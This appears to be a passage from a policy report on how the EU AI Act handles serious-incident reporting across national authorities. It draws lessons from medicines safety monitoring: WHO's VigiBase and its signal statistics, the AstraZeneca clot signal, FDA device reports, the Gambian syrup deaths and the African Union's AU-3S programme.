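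The Commission can open infringement proceedings against countries that are late in setting up their national authorities. Comments published by the Council of the EU (2026) show that Germany suggested extending the deadline, and that Ireland asked for further consideration of either an extension or a standstill before any infringement case. The Omnibus cites the delay in setting up national authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

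Little public information exists about the authorities' staff and budgets. The Act requires them to have adequate money, people and technical means, and member states must report to the Commission every two years on whether they do. Many authorities presumably have far fewer people working on AI than the AI Office's 36 enforcement staff, and some have added AI to their existing work in telecoms or consumer protection.

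By contrast, all 27 countries have named the bodies that protect fundamental rights. Hungary and Latvia list one each, and Austria, Belgium, Germany and Spain list about twenty each. The Omnibus lets these bodies request documents from the market surveillance authority and requires the two to help each other. Bodies in a country without a market surveillance authority cannot make these requests.

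### The AI Board and the shared database

On the AI Board, representatives of the member states coordinate how they apply the Act. The Board has met ten times since September 2024, including four times in 2026, according to the European Commission. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* that the September agenda included recent AI incidents and cooperation on market surveillance. Uuk reports that in November member states compared their experiences of market surveillance, among other subjects, and that the next meeting is expected in early March. The Board can discuss the previous quarter's incidents, but meeting every few months is too infrequent for comparing reports that arrive on a fifteen-day deadline.

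The Board's standing sub-group for market surveillance authorities is better suited to that. The AI Office's *MS nominations for Phase III AI Board Subgroups* describes it as the "administrative cooperation group" for AI, the EU's usual arrangement for inspectors who deal with the same kind of product. An Irish official could mention a faulty hiring tool there, and an Italian colleague might recognise it. But this depends on the right two people raising the matter.

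The EU also has a shared database, the Information and Communication System for Market Surveillance (ICSMS), which inspectors already use for products such as toys and electrical goods. Under the EU's general market surveillance law, Regulation 2019/1020, authorities must enter test reports, corrective actions and known injuries once they have checked a product in depth. ICSMS can save one authority from repeating another's investigation. It is less useful for spotting new problems, because this duty begins only after someone has suspected a product enough to examine it.

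A separate system, Safety Gate, carries urgent alerts about dangerous products, which the Commission forwards to all member states. Article 73 tells authorities to notify the Commission of incidents under the same provision of Regulation 2019/1020 that governs these alerts. Read literally, this could mean that every member state receives incident notices. But Safety Gate exists mainly for goods that burn, choke or poison people, so it is poorly suited to harms such as discrimination by a hiring tool. Because the high-risk rules have been postponed, nobody has had much chance to find out whether this arrangement works.

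### One hiring tool in six countries

Suppose a Spanish company launches a hiring tool in January 2028, after the high-risk rules begin to apply to such systems. Employers in six other member states use it to rank job applications. It marks down applicants with career gaps, and so rejects many women who have taken maternity leave. The *AI Act* lists CV-sorting software as high-risk, and large-scale discrimination in hiring would very likely breach EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

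If the provider recognises the problem, the system works fairly well. The provider has to report to all six authorities. The two-day deadline probably applies, because the Act's definition of a widespread infringement includes the same unlawful practice by the same company in at least three member states at once. With the authorities as they stood in June 2026, the six reports would go to these bodies:

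| Country | Who would receive the report | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyprus | The Commissioner of Communications | Designated |
| Germany | The Federal Network Agency | Draft law before parliament |
| Greece | Unknown | No authority designated |
| Ireland | One of fifteen bodies, probably the Workplace Relations Commission | Designated |
| Italy | The National Cybersecurity Agency | Designated |
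| Netherlands | One of ten bodies | Draft law |

*Ready, Set, Regulate* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) lists the Workplace Relations Commission among Ireland's authorities, and its staff would recognize a discrimination case. A cybersecurity agency or a telecoms regulator might classify the same report as a software fault. Each authority then informs its own country's rights bodies and notifies the European Commission, which receives six notices about one tool. Article 73 does not require the European Commission to compare the notices or to tell the Irish authority what the Italian one found.

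Other rules help later, once at least one authority has worked out what is wrong. Authorities must inform the Commission and other member states of the measures they adopt and the results of their risk evaluations, and they can propose joint investigations with the Commission.

More likely, the provider doesn't recognise the problem, or prefers not to. Each rejected applicant knows only that she didn't get an interview. A few complain, some to an equality body and others to a labour inspectorate or the employer. This kind of discrimination shows up only in statistics, and one country may have too few applicants to reveal it. Suppose that in each country the tool ranked 100 men and 100 women with similar qualifications, and shortlisted 20 of the men and 12 of the women. If the tool treated men and women alike, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about one time in eight, so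 an inspector could reasonably decide not to pursue it. Across all six countries, the tool shortlisted 120 of 600 men and 72 of 600 women. With equal treatment, a gap at least that large would occur by chance only about one time in 6,000.

No rule requires anyone to do this sum. The provider could do it most easily, since it can look across all its customers, but it has the most to lose from the answer. The two-day deadline doesn't help, because it starts only once the company has noticed the same failure in several countries. A single authority could demand the provider's data and documentation, and might find the pattern without the other five, but it would need a reason to ask and someone who could analyse the reply.

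If the company that makes the hiring tool also develops the general-purpose model inside it, the Omnibus puts the AI Office in charge of supervising the tool. There are exceptions, but hiring isn't one of them. The provider then sends all its reports to the AI Office instead of the six authorities. But the AI Office is only required to pass the relevant information to the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If an American developer has its representative in Ireland, the Irish authority is told, but no rule guarantees that the other five will be, even though people in those countries lost jobs. The Omnibus does require the AI Office to warn a country's authority before restricting or withdrawing the tool there.

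An authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to look into the tool. It must send the request through its country's single point of contact and give well-founded reasons. An authority that never saw the incident reports may struggle to give them. The AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act.

### A central hub, or authorities close to the harm?

The numbers in the hiring-tool example are one argument for a central hub, and the shortage of experts is another. Few small countries can employ someone who knows how to test a hiring model for bias, but the AI Office could hire one such person to serve all 27 member states. Companies would also deal with only one body. The Omnibus moves partway towards such a hub, and the Future of Privacy Forum sees it as part of a wider move by the Commission to centralise the supervision of digital services.

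A hub in Brussels is badly placed to hear about harm. A job applicant in Nicosia will complain in Greek to an office she has heard of, and the Commission expects complaints from individuals to be essential to enforcement. Whether a rejection was unlawful can also depend on national employment law and on how local employers recruit. A hub may also be too slow, since a national authority has seven days to take measures after a provider's report, while the AI Office may take four months to answer a request from a national authority.

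The AI Office might also be overwhelmed. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained in the autumn that enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he would like, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026). If reports went only to Brussels and nobody there had time to read them, the national authorities could not make up for it.

The EU doesn't have to choose between national authorities and a hub, because the arguments for each mostly concern different jobs. National authorities are better at receiving complaints and dealing with employers, while a hub is better at comparing reports. The Commission is already due to receive a notice of every serious incident that reaches a national authority. To serve as the hub, it would need to keep the notices where all the authorities could search them, record the name and version of the underlying model, and pay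 a few analysts to look for repeats. For the systems that the AI Office supervises, it could send each report to every country where the incident occurred, as providers of other high-risk systems must already do.

A hub would still depend heavily on what providers choose to admit, unless other people could report to it safely. In November 2026, the Future of Life Institute asked the Commission, in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*, to better protect third parties who give it information. For the hiring tool, these could include a recruiter who noticed that the shortlists contained hardly any mothers.

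## The WHO drug-monitoring programme: pooling reports from national centres

Medicines regulators have had a hub for reports from many countries since 1968, which the EU's AI authorities still lack. Its members are independent states with very unequal resources, and it cannot give them orders. Its record is long enough to show where pooling reports works and where it fails.

### From ten countries to more than 170

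From the late 1950s, companies in many countries sold thalidomide, a sedative that pregnant women often took for nausea. It caused severe malformations in thousands of babies before companies began withdrawing it in late 1961. Doctors in different countries saw the same malformations, but nobody collected the cases internationally.

In 1963 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) called for "a systematic collection of information on serious adverse drug reactions", as WHO's *Networks* recounts. The WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring began five years later with ten countries. All ten were rich, according to Khan, Hamid and Babar (2023), in *Pharmacovigilance in High-Income Countries*. (Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of medicines for harmful effects.)

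The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, a non-profit foundation in Sweden with about 200 staff, has run the programme since 1978 under an agreement between WHO and the Swedish government. WHO now counts more than 170 countries and territories as full or associate members, while the centre counts more than 180 countries and regions. The centre can't ban a medicine or fine a company, so a national authority that sends it a report isn't giving evidence to another enforcement body.

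A small country can take years to become a full member of the programme. Belize became an associate member in 2020 and a full member in June 2026 (PAHO, *Belize Achieves Full Membership in the WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring*, 2026). PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas, helped Belize train health workers and connect its reporting system to the global database.

### How a report reaches Uppsala, and what comes back

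A doctor, pharmacist, patient or drug company that suspects that a medicine caused a reaction can report it, without proof, to the national centre, which is usually part of the health ministry or the medicines regulator. The national centre reviews the report and sends it to Uppsala for inclusion in VigiBase, the global database. *Adverse Event Reporting with Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors in Older Patients* lists what a record contains: the patient's age and sex, the reaction and its outcome, the medicines and their dates, the country, the type of reporter, and which medicine the reporter suspects.

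The reports are comparable because they use the same codes. *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* describes the two dictionaries, MedDRA for reactions and WHODrug for medicines. If a Greek doctor and a Thai pharmacist describe the same liver problem in different words, coders can file both reports under one MedDRA term. Analysts can also use WHODrug to find all brands that contain the same ingredient, much as an AI regulator would need to find all products built on one model.

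Members should send their reports at least every three months, and preferably more often, according to Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Being a member of the WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring*. That interval is tolerable for a medicine that stays on sale for decades, but it would be too long for an AI model that its provider might replace within three months.

In return, members can search VigiBase and hear early and informally about possible problems, from Uppsala or from each other. They also get training and two pieces of software: VigiFlow, which stores and manages reports, and VigiLyze, which analyses them. For a country like Belize, which reports through VigiFlow, the training and software may be more useful than the warnings, since a national centre with a handful of staff could hardly build such tools itself. Uppsala also benefits, because reports entered in its software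 arrive in the right format.

### Who sends the reports

VigiBase held 42.4 million reports at the end of 2025, according to *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026). Removing duplicates, which can arise when a doctor and a drug company both report the same patient, left about 39.5 million. Excluding reports on COVID-19 vaccines, 41% of reports came from consumers, 40% from physicians and 14% from pharmacists, so a system that accepted reports only from professionals would have lost a large part of its data.

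Most of the reports come from richer regions. On the same basis, the Americas supplied 43.7%, Europe 26.7% and the Western Pacific, which includes Japan and China, 21.1%. WHO's African Region supplied 1.6%, although roughly 15% of the world's people live there. Its reporting rate per person is therefore about a tenth of the world average.

These shares are by region, which is only a rough guide to income. But *Progress in Immunization Safety Monitoring* compared countries by income for 2018 and found the same tendency. Richer countries reported vaccine reactions to VigiBase more often, and they reported more serious ones.

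The gap has more to do with resources than with membership. *Building functional and sustainable pharmacovigilance systems* (Menang, van Eeuwijk and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual problems in poorer countries: few staff, high turnover, dependence on donors, and unenforced rules. By December 2024, only 15 low- and middle-income countries had reached the third of WHO's four levels of regulatory maturity, which means a system that works well. Nine of the 12 officials and experts interviewed for the paper said that problems with particular medicines had prompted countries to set up monitoring, as thalidomide had for the programme's founders.

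The Uppsala Monitoring Centre can analyse only the reports that members send, so its data are poorest for countries with weak national centres. Reactions can depend on local genetics, diseases and health services, and reports from rich countries may reveal little about a malaria vaccine that few of their residents receive. African regulators have responded partly by reviewing some safety data together.

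### Finding a signal without counting the users

Nobody knows how many people in 170 countries took a given medicine last year, so analysts in Uppsala use a method called disproportionality analysis. They compare a reaction's share of the reports about one drug with its share of all reports in the database. If a reaction makes up 0.1% of all reports but 0.4% of the reports about one drug, the drug deserves a closer look.

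A hypothetical database holds ten million reports, of which 3,000 mention a certain drug, 10,000 mention a certain reaction, and 12 mention both.

| | This reaction | Other reactions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| This drug | a = 12 | b = 2,988 | 3,000 |
| All other drugs | c = 9,988 | d = 9,987,012 | 9,997,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,990,000 | 10,000,000 |

The reporting odds ratio compares the odds of seeing the reaction in a report about the drug with the odds in reports about all other drugs:

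ROR = (a/b) ÷ (c/d)

Here the ratio is about 4.0, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3 to 7.1. A value of 1 would mean that people report the reaction no more often with this drug than with others.

The information component, or IC, starts from the number of reports one would expect if the drug and the reaction had nothing to do with each other. To find the expected number, multiply the reports about the drug by the reports of the reaction and divide by all the reports in the database. In this case that is 3,000 × 10,000 ÷ 10,000,000, or 3. Then:

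IC = log₂((observed + 0.5) ÷ (expected + 0.5))

With 12 reports observed and 3 expected, the IC is log₂(12.5 ÷ 3.5), or about 1.84. An IC of 0 means the two numbers match, and each additional point means the ratio in parentheses doubles. Adding 0.5 to both numbers keeps tiny counts from producing huge scores. Without it, a single report against an expected 0.01 would look 100 times as frequent as expected.

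The adjustment isn't enough on its own, because a high score can still rest on two or three reports. Analysts therefore look at the lower end of the 95% interval, for which *Cardiovascular toxicity profiles of immune checkpoint inhibitors with or without angiogenesis inhibitors* gives this formula:

Lower bound = IC − 3.3 ÷ (observed + 0.5)^0.5 − 2 ÷ (observed + 0.5)^1.5

The lower bound for the 12 reports is about 0.86. Uppsala counts a pair as a statistical signal when its lower bound is above 0, according to *A Disproportionality Analysis for Association of Systemic Capillary Leak Syndrome with COVID-19 Vaccination*, so this pair qualifies.

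| Case | Observed | Expected | IC | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pooled database | 12 | 3 | 1.84 | 0.86 |
| A much rarer pair | 2 | 0.2 | 1.84 | −0.76 |
| One of four equal countries, alone | 3 | 0.75 | 1.49 | −0.58 |

The rarer pair has the same IC as the first, but two reports could easily be a coincidence. The last row shows why pooling helps. If four countries each hold a quarter of the database, none of them can distinguish its own three reports from chance, but they can if they combine their reports.

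This approach tolerates a good deal of under-reporting. If people everywhere reported half as many reactions of every kind, all four cells of the table would halve, so the reporting odds ratio would stay the same and only its confidence interval would widen.

### What the statistics cannot show

*Evaluation of the safety profile of rotavirus vaccines* describes the role of the reports as revealing unusual or unexpected patterns. The reports can't establish that the drug caused the reaction. A reporting odds ratio of 4 doesn't mean that the drug makes the reaction four times as likely, and it doesn't show how many users are affected. To learn that, a regulator has to find out how many people took the drug, or run a proper study.

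The comparison also misses a drug that causes every kind of reaction more often than other drugs do. If it caused each kind ten times as often, a and b would both be ten times as large and the ratio would not change. The comparison would likewise miss an AI model that failed more often than other models at everything.

Uneven reporting can create false signals or hide real ones. A newspaper story about one side effect may prompt many reports of it, and the ratio will rise even if the drug is harmless. A large number of reports about another product can hide a real problem. Panajotovikj and Mestres found that COVID-19 vaccines appear in 13.9% of all VigiBase reports. If many of the reports of heart inflammation concern vaccines, the expected number for every other drug goes up, and a drug that does inflame the heart stands out less.

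Panajotovikj and Mestres counted 8,485 drugs and 24,537 reaction terms across VigiBase and three national databases, which makes more than 200 million possible pairs. Most never occur in a report, but with so many comparisons, some harmless pairs are also bound to cross the threshold by chance. People with medical training then have to read the reports behind each score, and the statistics mainly help them decide what to read first. An AI hub that bought the software without hiring expert readers would get little from it.

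### Rare blood clots after the AstraZeneca vaccine

In March 2021, European regulators found a disorder so rare that most of them had seen one case or none. They pooled their reports in EudraVigilance, the EU's own database, run by the European Medicines Agency (EMA). The EU and its close neighbours had given more than five million doses of AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine since the end of January, and Britain had given nearly ten million.

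The sequence below comes mostly from EMA's *Signal assessment report on embolic and thrombotic events (SMQ) with COVID-19 Vaccine* (2021).

| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 March | Austria suspends one batch of the vaccine after reports of blood clots |
| 8 March | An analysis of all types of clot finds no increased risk |
| 11 March | Denmark and Norway stop using the vaccine |
| 12 March | Belgium, which leads the assessment for the EU, confirms that the reports amount to a signal |
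| 13 March | Norway alerts other countries to three people with clots in the veins of the brain and low platelets |
| 15 March | Germany's vaccine regulator describes seven cases of clots with low platelets, six of them with clots in the brain's veins |
| 18 March | EMA's safety committee concludes that the vaccine may be linked to very rare clots of this kind |
| 7 April | The committee adopts a second recommendation, and the disorder becomes a listed side effect |

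In Austria's two most serious cases, one person died of multiple clots and another was hospitalised with a clot in the lungs. The suspected batch held a million doses and had gone to 17 countries, according to EMA's *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca* (2021). Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Luxembourg also suspended the batch. It was natural at that point to suspect a manufacturing fault, though EMA thought this unlikely.

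When EMA searched the database on 11 March, it found 269 cases of clots, 224 of them from Britain. Fifteen countries of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) had contributed another 30. Ten of those countries had only one case each, too few for a regulator to draw a conclusion from.

At first, however, the pooled reports were falsely reassuring. In its update that day, EMA reported 30 cases among almost five million vaccinated people, no more than would be expected without a vaccine. The figure was correct, but it covered too broad a category of clots. Clots are common, especially in older people, and the median age in the 269 cases was 70, so a few unusual cases in young adults were hard to spot among the ordinary ones. *Analysis of Thrombotic Adverse Reactions of COVID-19 AstraZeneca Vaccine Reported to EudraVigilance Database* counted reports similarly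 up to 12 March and found only "extremely rare events".

Norwegian doctors recognised an unusual combination of severe clots and very few platelets in previously healthy health workers who had recently received the vaccine. Platelets help blood to clot, so a patient with very few of them should be prone to bleeding. *Vaccine Induced Immune Thrombotic Thrombocytopenia Causing a Severe Form of Cerebral Venous Thrombosis* describes five such cases of brain clots within two weeks, in a country that had given 132,488 first doses. The highest background rate in EMA's report is 15.7 clots of this type per million people a year, which would give about 0.08 cases in two weeks among 132,488 people.

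Norway, with 5.4 million people, therefore had strong evidence of its own, but it didn't know whether the same thing was happening elsewhere or whether a bad batch was to blame. Once Norway and Germany had described the pattern, EMA could look for it in everyone's reports. By 16 March, about 20 million people in Britain and the European Economic Area had received the vaccine, and EMA had reviewed 18 cases of clots in the brain's veins. EMA would have expected 1.35 cases within 14 days of a dose among vaccinated people under 50, but there had been 12. It found no sign that particular batches or factories were responsible. The total number of clots of all kinds was still lower than expected.

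The committee reached its conclusion five days after Norway's alert. Finding the disorder required both a large pool of reports and the right question from a small member. Counting reports by category would not have found it, at least not so soon. A hub for AI incidents would likewise need a way for a doctor or an inspector to report that two odd details keep appearing together.

EMA could also draw on countries' counts of vaccine doses and records of who got them. AI regulators mostly lack comparable data. With it, EMA could calculate how many clots to expect from the population's normal rate. That rate was uncertain, with older estimates as low as two cases per million people a year. But even if EMA had assumed three times as many cases in the under-50s, it would have expected only about four.

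One assessment, led by Belgium, gave all the countries the same facts, including the ten that had contributed a single case, but they did not reach a common decision. On 11 March EMA held that vaccination could continue, while Denmark and others had already paused it. A week later the committee still judged that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks. Some of the pauses may have led to deaths by delaying protection against COVID-19, but countries with few infections or plenty of other vaccines risked less by waiting.

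### How much goes unreported

The vaccine was an unusually favourable case, since doctors everywhere were watching for side effects. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a median under-reporting rate of 94% for ordinary medicines. At that rate, only about one reaction in 17 reaches a regulator, and the 12 reports in the worked example would represent about 200 patients. Under-reporting is probably higher in countries whose national centres have few staff or little money.

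A fall in reporting hinders detection in the same way as splitting the database between countries. If reporting of every kind fell to a quarter of its level in the worked example, analysts would have only three reports and could not distinguish them from chance. They would have to wait for more reports, even though the drug would be just as harmful.

Waiting helps only if somebody eventually reports the harm. Doctors are more likely to report a reaction that is sudden, severe and new to them than a slight worsening of a condition their patients often have anyway. Statistical analysis cannot detect a type of harm that nobody reports, and AI causes a good deal of this kind of harm.

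### AI-enabled medical devices in an American reporting system

The United States has applied a long-established reporting system to AI on a large scale. Its Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports about medical devices in a database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they happened again. The last category covers many near misses, which the EU's AI Act leaves out.

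In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined the reports on AI-enabled devices from 2010 to 2023 and matched 823 devices to 943 reports, little more than one report per device over 14 years. A laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose meter that works with a phone app accounted for 594 of the reports. Babic and colleagues also write that fewer than five devices produced over 98% of the reports. Their table doesn't support that figure, since the four largest product categories account for 82%, but the concentration is high either way.

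These reports don't establish that the two products are dangerous, because nobody knows how often people used each device, and the manufacturers may be more conscientious than others about reporting. A product with few reports can also have a serious fault. One system for monitoring patients' heart signals remotely had only two reports, but in both it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

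Many of the forms were too incomplete to help an investigator. None of the 943 gave the location of the event, and 32% lacked its date, compared with 22% for medical devices in general. The missing locations matter especially for AI, because a model that works in one hospital may fail in another with different patients. Some manufacturers asked the user for more information and got no reply.

The classifications were unreliable too. About 91% of the reports described malfunctions. Only two described deaths, and the text of both indicated that the device had nothing to do with the death. Another report recorded an injury after a heart scan wrongly came back clear, but the company found that a human analyst had made the mistake. Several complaints about the glucose meter turned out to involve user error, such as an expired test strip.

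Better form-filling would fix some of this. It would not fix the larger problem, which is that the forms ask about one event and one patient. Babic and colleagues describe several ways in which an AI device can go wrong without producing an event to report:

- The link between symptoms and disease changes, or differs in a new place. Babic and colleagues call this concept drift. A tool built around the illnesses common in New York may do worse in California, where other conditions are more common.
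- The patients change while the disease stays the same, which is covariate shift. A glucose monitor trained on obese younger men may be less accurate for older men who are not obese.
- Patients who are medically alike get different answers. A skin cancer model that relies on the contrast between a mole and the surrounding skin could raise more false alarms for pale patients.
- The software gives correct results in a form that users misread. A doctor who sees a risk expressed in log odds, a statistical scale, may not know how to turn it into a probability.
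- The tool is of so little use that doctors ignore it. They have no reason to tell the manufacturer, and the manufacturer has nothing to tell the FDA.

Probabilities illustrate why single reports can't reveal such faults. Suppose a device gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. The device may still be correct, since one in five such patients should be healthy. But if it gives the same 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, its estimates are clearly too high. All 100 forms could be accurate and complete, and no single form would reveal the fault. Similarly, only the totals revealed that the hiring tool rejected too many mothers.

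Disproportionality statistics can find an unusual cluster among reported failures, and analysts could apply them to AI incident databases if the reports used common terms. But they can't detect failures that nobody reports, and a model that gradually becomes less accurate for one group of patients may generate no reports.

Babic and colleagues therefore propose that, in addition to reporting single events, manufacturers tell the FDA every three months about significant changes to a device's training data or to the conditions in which people use it. The manufacturer would also check whether similar patients get similar results and assess how the device performs for different groups. A second proposal is a label, like the one on packaged food, that lists the kinds of patients on whom the company trained and tested the device.

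Periodic reports also have weaknesses. The manufacturer would be assessing its own product, and it may not know that a hospital has begun to use the device on different patients. Many small regulators also have nobody to check the calculations. But they wouldn't each need to commission separate tests. If the FDA adopted the proposal, a regulator elsewhere could require the company to submit a copy of its American update as a condition of selling the device, and ask it to add results for local patients.

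## Medicines safety shared among African regulators, and the contaminated syrup deaths in the Gambia

Some medicines regulators cannot do all their own checking and must rely on what others find. In 2022 the Gambia, a West African country of about 2.5 million people, had no laboratory that could test medicines, and contaminated cough and cold syrups killed at least 66 children there. Around the same time, five larger African countries were pooling their reports on COVID-19 vaccines and assessing them jointly.

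### From a doctor's suspicion to a worldwide alert

In June and July 2022, a children's kidney specialist at the Gambia's only teaching hospital saw an unusual number of small children who had stopped passing urine, and alerted the health ministry on 26 July. *Acute Kidney Injury Among Children Likely Associated with Diethylene Glycol–Contaminated Medications* (Bastani, Jammeh and colleagues, 2023) explains that the Gambia didn't routinely count such cases, so the ministry had no normal rate to compare them with. It had to trust the specialist's judgement. Having one teaching hospital probably helped, because the same doctors saw many of the worst cases.

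Most of the dates below come from Bastani and colleagues, a team that included staff from the ministry and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

| Date in 2022 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 June | The syrups enter the country |
| 26 July | The specialist alerts the ministry |
| 12 August | Hospitals and clinics have reported 37 cases and 30 deaths |
| 23 August | The ministry asks the CDC for help |
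| 7 September | The ministry tells the public to stop using paracetamol syrup |
| 10 or 16 September (accounts differ) | It does the same for promethazine syrup |
| 29 September | The ministry has identified 78 cases, of whom 66 have died |
| 4 October | The ministry suspends all imports from the manufacturer |
| 5 October | WHO issues a worldwide alert |

The alert came 71 days after the specialist's warning. Part of the delay came from disagreement about the cause. There had been floods, and some officials blamed *E. coli*, a bacterium that can damage the kidneys. Doctors at the hospital suspected medicines as early as July, but Malagen's *AKI Tragedy Exposed* quotes a senior doctor as saying that "in the beginning, they did not believe us".

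Parents often couldn't say what their children had taken. Investigators asked the caregivers of 26 of the children about medicines. All 26 had given the child a syrup, but only 14 could name the manufacturer of any medicine they had used. Eight of those 14 named the same company.

Testing took much of the remaining time. Gambian law had provided for a national laboratory years earlier, but the ministry never set one up, as the health minister acknowledged in *MoH's statement at launch of AKI presidential taskforce report* (Samateh, 2023). WHO's country office helped send samples to Senegal, Ghana, France and Switzerland. Some had gone abroad by the time of the paracetamol ban, according to Daily Sabah's *Gambia to suspend paracetamol syrup sales amid child deaths*, and WHO told India of its findings before the end of September, VOA reported. The Gambia therefore waited about two months after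 the first warning for results that a laboratory in Banjul might have produced much sooner.

Four of the 23 medicines tested contained diethylene glycol and ethylene glycol, toxic solvents used in antifreeze. The labels on all four named Maiden Pharmaceuticals, a company in the Indian state of Haryana, as the manufacturer. Maiden has consistently denied wrongdoing.

The ministry banned paracetamol and promethazine syrups before it had the results, although its own medicines regulator had said there was too little data for a general ban on paracetamol syrup. None of the four contaminated products was a paracetamol syrup, but one was a promethazine syrup. The ministry was still right to act, because if it had been wrong about both, parents would have gone without two common syrups for a few weeks.

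Later work strengthened the evidence that the syrups caused the outbreak. Bittaye, Byakika-Tusiime and colleagues (2025), in *Causes and risk factors for an acute kidney injury outbreak among children*, compared 63 sick children with 258 others from the same villages. Of the sick children, 59% had taken at least one of the four products, versus 6% of the others. The outbreak, which had a final count of 70 deaths, also ended after the government removed the syrups from sale.

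### Each country expected the other to check

Gambian law required importers to register every medicine and supply evidence that it was safe and effective. The regulator, the Medicines Control Agency, instead let them "list" products by giving basic details for use in a recall. By October 2022 it had registered only 905 of the more than 5,000 medicines in circulation, according to Malagen. The Wire reports that the importer of the syrups told a presidential task force it had relied on a certificate of good manufacturing practice that India's regulator had given Maiden. India's health ministry said that importing countries usually test the products themselves.

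Vietnam had put Maiden on a blacklist of 39 Indian firms in 2014, and several Indian states had prosecuted it over substandard medicines, according to Chemistry World. These records were public. If regulators had kept a shared list of such findings, even an agency without a laboratory could have looked the company up.

India responded fairly quickly at first. In early October inspectors found about a dozen breaches at Maiden's premises, including missing test records and batch numbers, and the state of Haryana stopped production. But the national government was reluctant to accept that the syrups had killed anyone, and it asked WHO for proof of a direct causal link. On 13 December India's drugs controller wrote to WHO that a government laboratory had tested control samples of all four products and found neither of the two solvents, as MyJoyOnline's *Gambia panel says India firm culpable for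 cough syrup deaths* recounts. Manufacturers normally keep control samples themselves, so a clean result doesn't show what was in the bottles in the Gambia.

An Indian expert committee also cleared the company, but the government never published the committee's report and WHO did not accept it. According to The Wire, India's letter to WHO drew on a press report in which an employee of the Gambian regulator had blamed *E. coli*. The task force later found that this employee was also the importer's supervising pharmacist.

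WHO could warn other countries without India's consent, although it couldn't close the factory or make India agree with it. Five days after the alert, South Africa's regulator, SAHPRA (2022), told the public that none of the four products was registered in South Africa but that they might have reached other countries. If the exporting country could have vetoed the alert, other regulators might have waited months for it. AI regulators should consider this risk when they design a network that includes the countries where the largest developers are based.

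### Did the alert help elsewhere?

WHO's *Medical Product Alert N°6/2022* (2022) named the four syrups and their stated manufacturer. IDDO's *Medical Product Alerts* lists five more alerts that WHO had issued by August 2023 about liquid medicines containing the same solvents. Together, the six alerts covered every WHO region except the Americas, and another alert that December covered the Americas too.

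The best evidence that the first alert saved time comes from Indonesia, where doctors had seen kidney failure in children rise from August 2022 without finding the cause. The health minister, Budi Gunadi Sadikin, said that the news from the Gambia led his ministry to test patients for the same solvents. The ministry halted syrup sales about two weeks after WHO's alert. Even so, more than 200 Indonesian children died. Indonesian companies had made the syrups, so the ministry needed the name of the poison rather than the product names in the alert.

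The alert made no obvious difference in Uzbekistan. Its health ministry announced in late December 2022, more than eleven weeks after the alert, that 18 children had died after taking a syrup from a different Indian company. Prosecutors later put the number at 68.

In September and October 2025, more than 20 children died in India, most of them in the state of Madhya Pradesh, after taking a cough syrup from Tamil Nadu. Tamil Nadu's regulator found diethylene glycol in the syrup within days of Madhya Pradesh asking for help, but by then about a month had passed since the first deaths. Testing was far quicker than in the Gambia, and the delay was in suspecting the medicine, even though WHO had warned every country about this type of poisoning three years earlier.

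Three countries are too few to show much about the effect of an alert, and they differ in many other ways. The hazard was already old in 2022. *Protective factors against acute kidney injury in children* reports at least 15 major outbreaks of diethylene glycol poisoning since 1937. The brand and the manufacturer keep changing, so a regulator that only looks for the products named in the last alert will miss the next contaminated product. Likewise, an alert about an AI system should describe how the system failed and how to test for the fault, since other products may share it.

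The Gambian regulator widened its search, and between October and December 2022 its tests found the same solvents in two more syrups, one Cambodian and one Pakistani. According to Malagen, the regulator did not tell importers until 13 February and issued no public recall.

Removing the original syrups was difficult too. The ministry announced in December that it had recovered more than 42,000 bottles, which left over 7,000 missing. The warning had reached governments all over the world within days, but almost three months later a nurse at a community health centre in the Gambia gave one of the banned syrups to a four-year-old girl, who died on New Year's Day.

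### How five countries judged vaccine reports together

The African Union Smart Safety Surveillance programme, or AU-3S, addresses a different problem. Most African countries have too few reports to find a rare side effect alone. The African Union's development agency, AUDA-NEPAD, set up the programme in 2020 with money from the Gates Foundation. The first members were Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria and South Africa, and Kenya joined later. Together the five have about 35% of Africa's population.

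A health worker or patient could report a suspected reaction to a COVID-19 vaccine through a phone app. The report went to the national database and on to VigiBase, WHO's global database. It also went into a pool of reports from the five countries. VigiBase holds so few African reports that a problem specific to African patients might be hard to see there. Software searched the pool for reactions that people reported unusually often with a particular vaccine. Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, hosted the pool on its own system at first.

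According to AUDA-NEPAD's *Terms of Reference for the AU-3S Joint Signal Management Group*, a secretariat then checked each possible signal and decided which were most urgent. AUDA-NEPAD led the secretariat with help from foreign regulators. A joint group then assessed the signals medically. In October 2022 it had 18 members: six from South Africa, five from Ghana, four from Ethiopia and three from Nigeria. They came from regulators, vaccination programmes, national expert committees and universities, and none could have ties to the medical products industry.

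The group needed seven members from at least three countries to hold a meeting, and it decided by consensus. Its recommendations went to each country's experts. The countries kept ownership of their data, decided for themselves what to do and handled all communication with the public.

Consensus can be slow, and a majority may talk a worried minority out of a good idea. These problems matter less here because the group only gives advice, so a country that disagreed could still suspend a vaccine, as Denmark and Norway did with AstraZeneca's in 2021. In return for its reports, each country got a medical review by specialists it might not have at home, along with training and the app.

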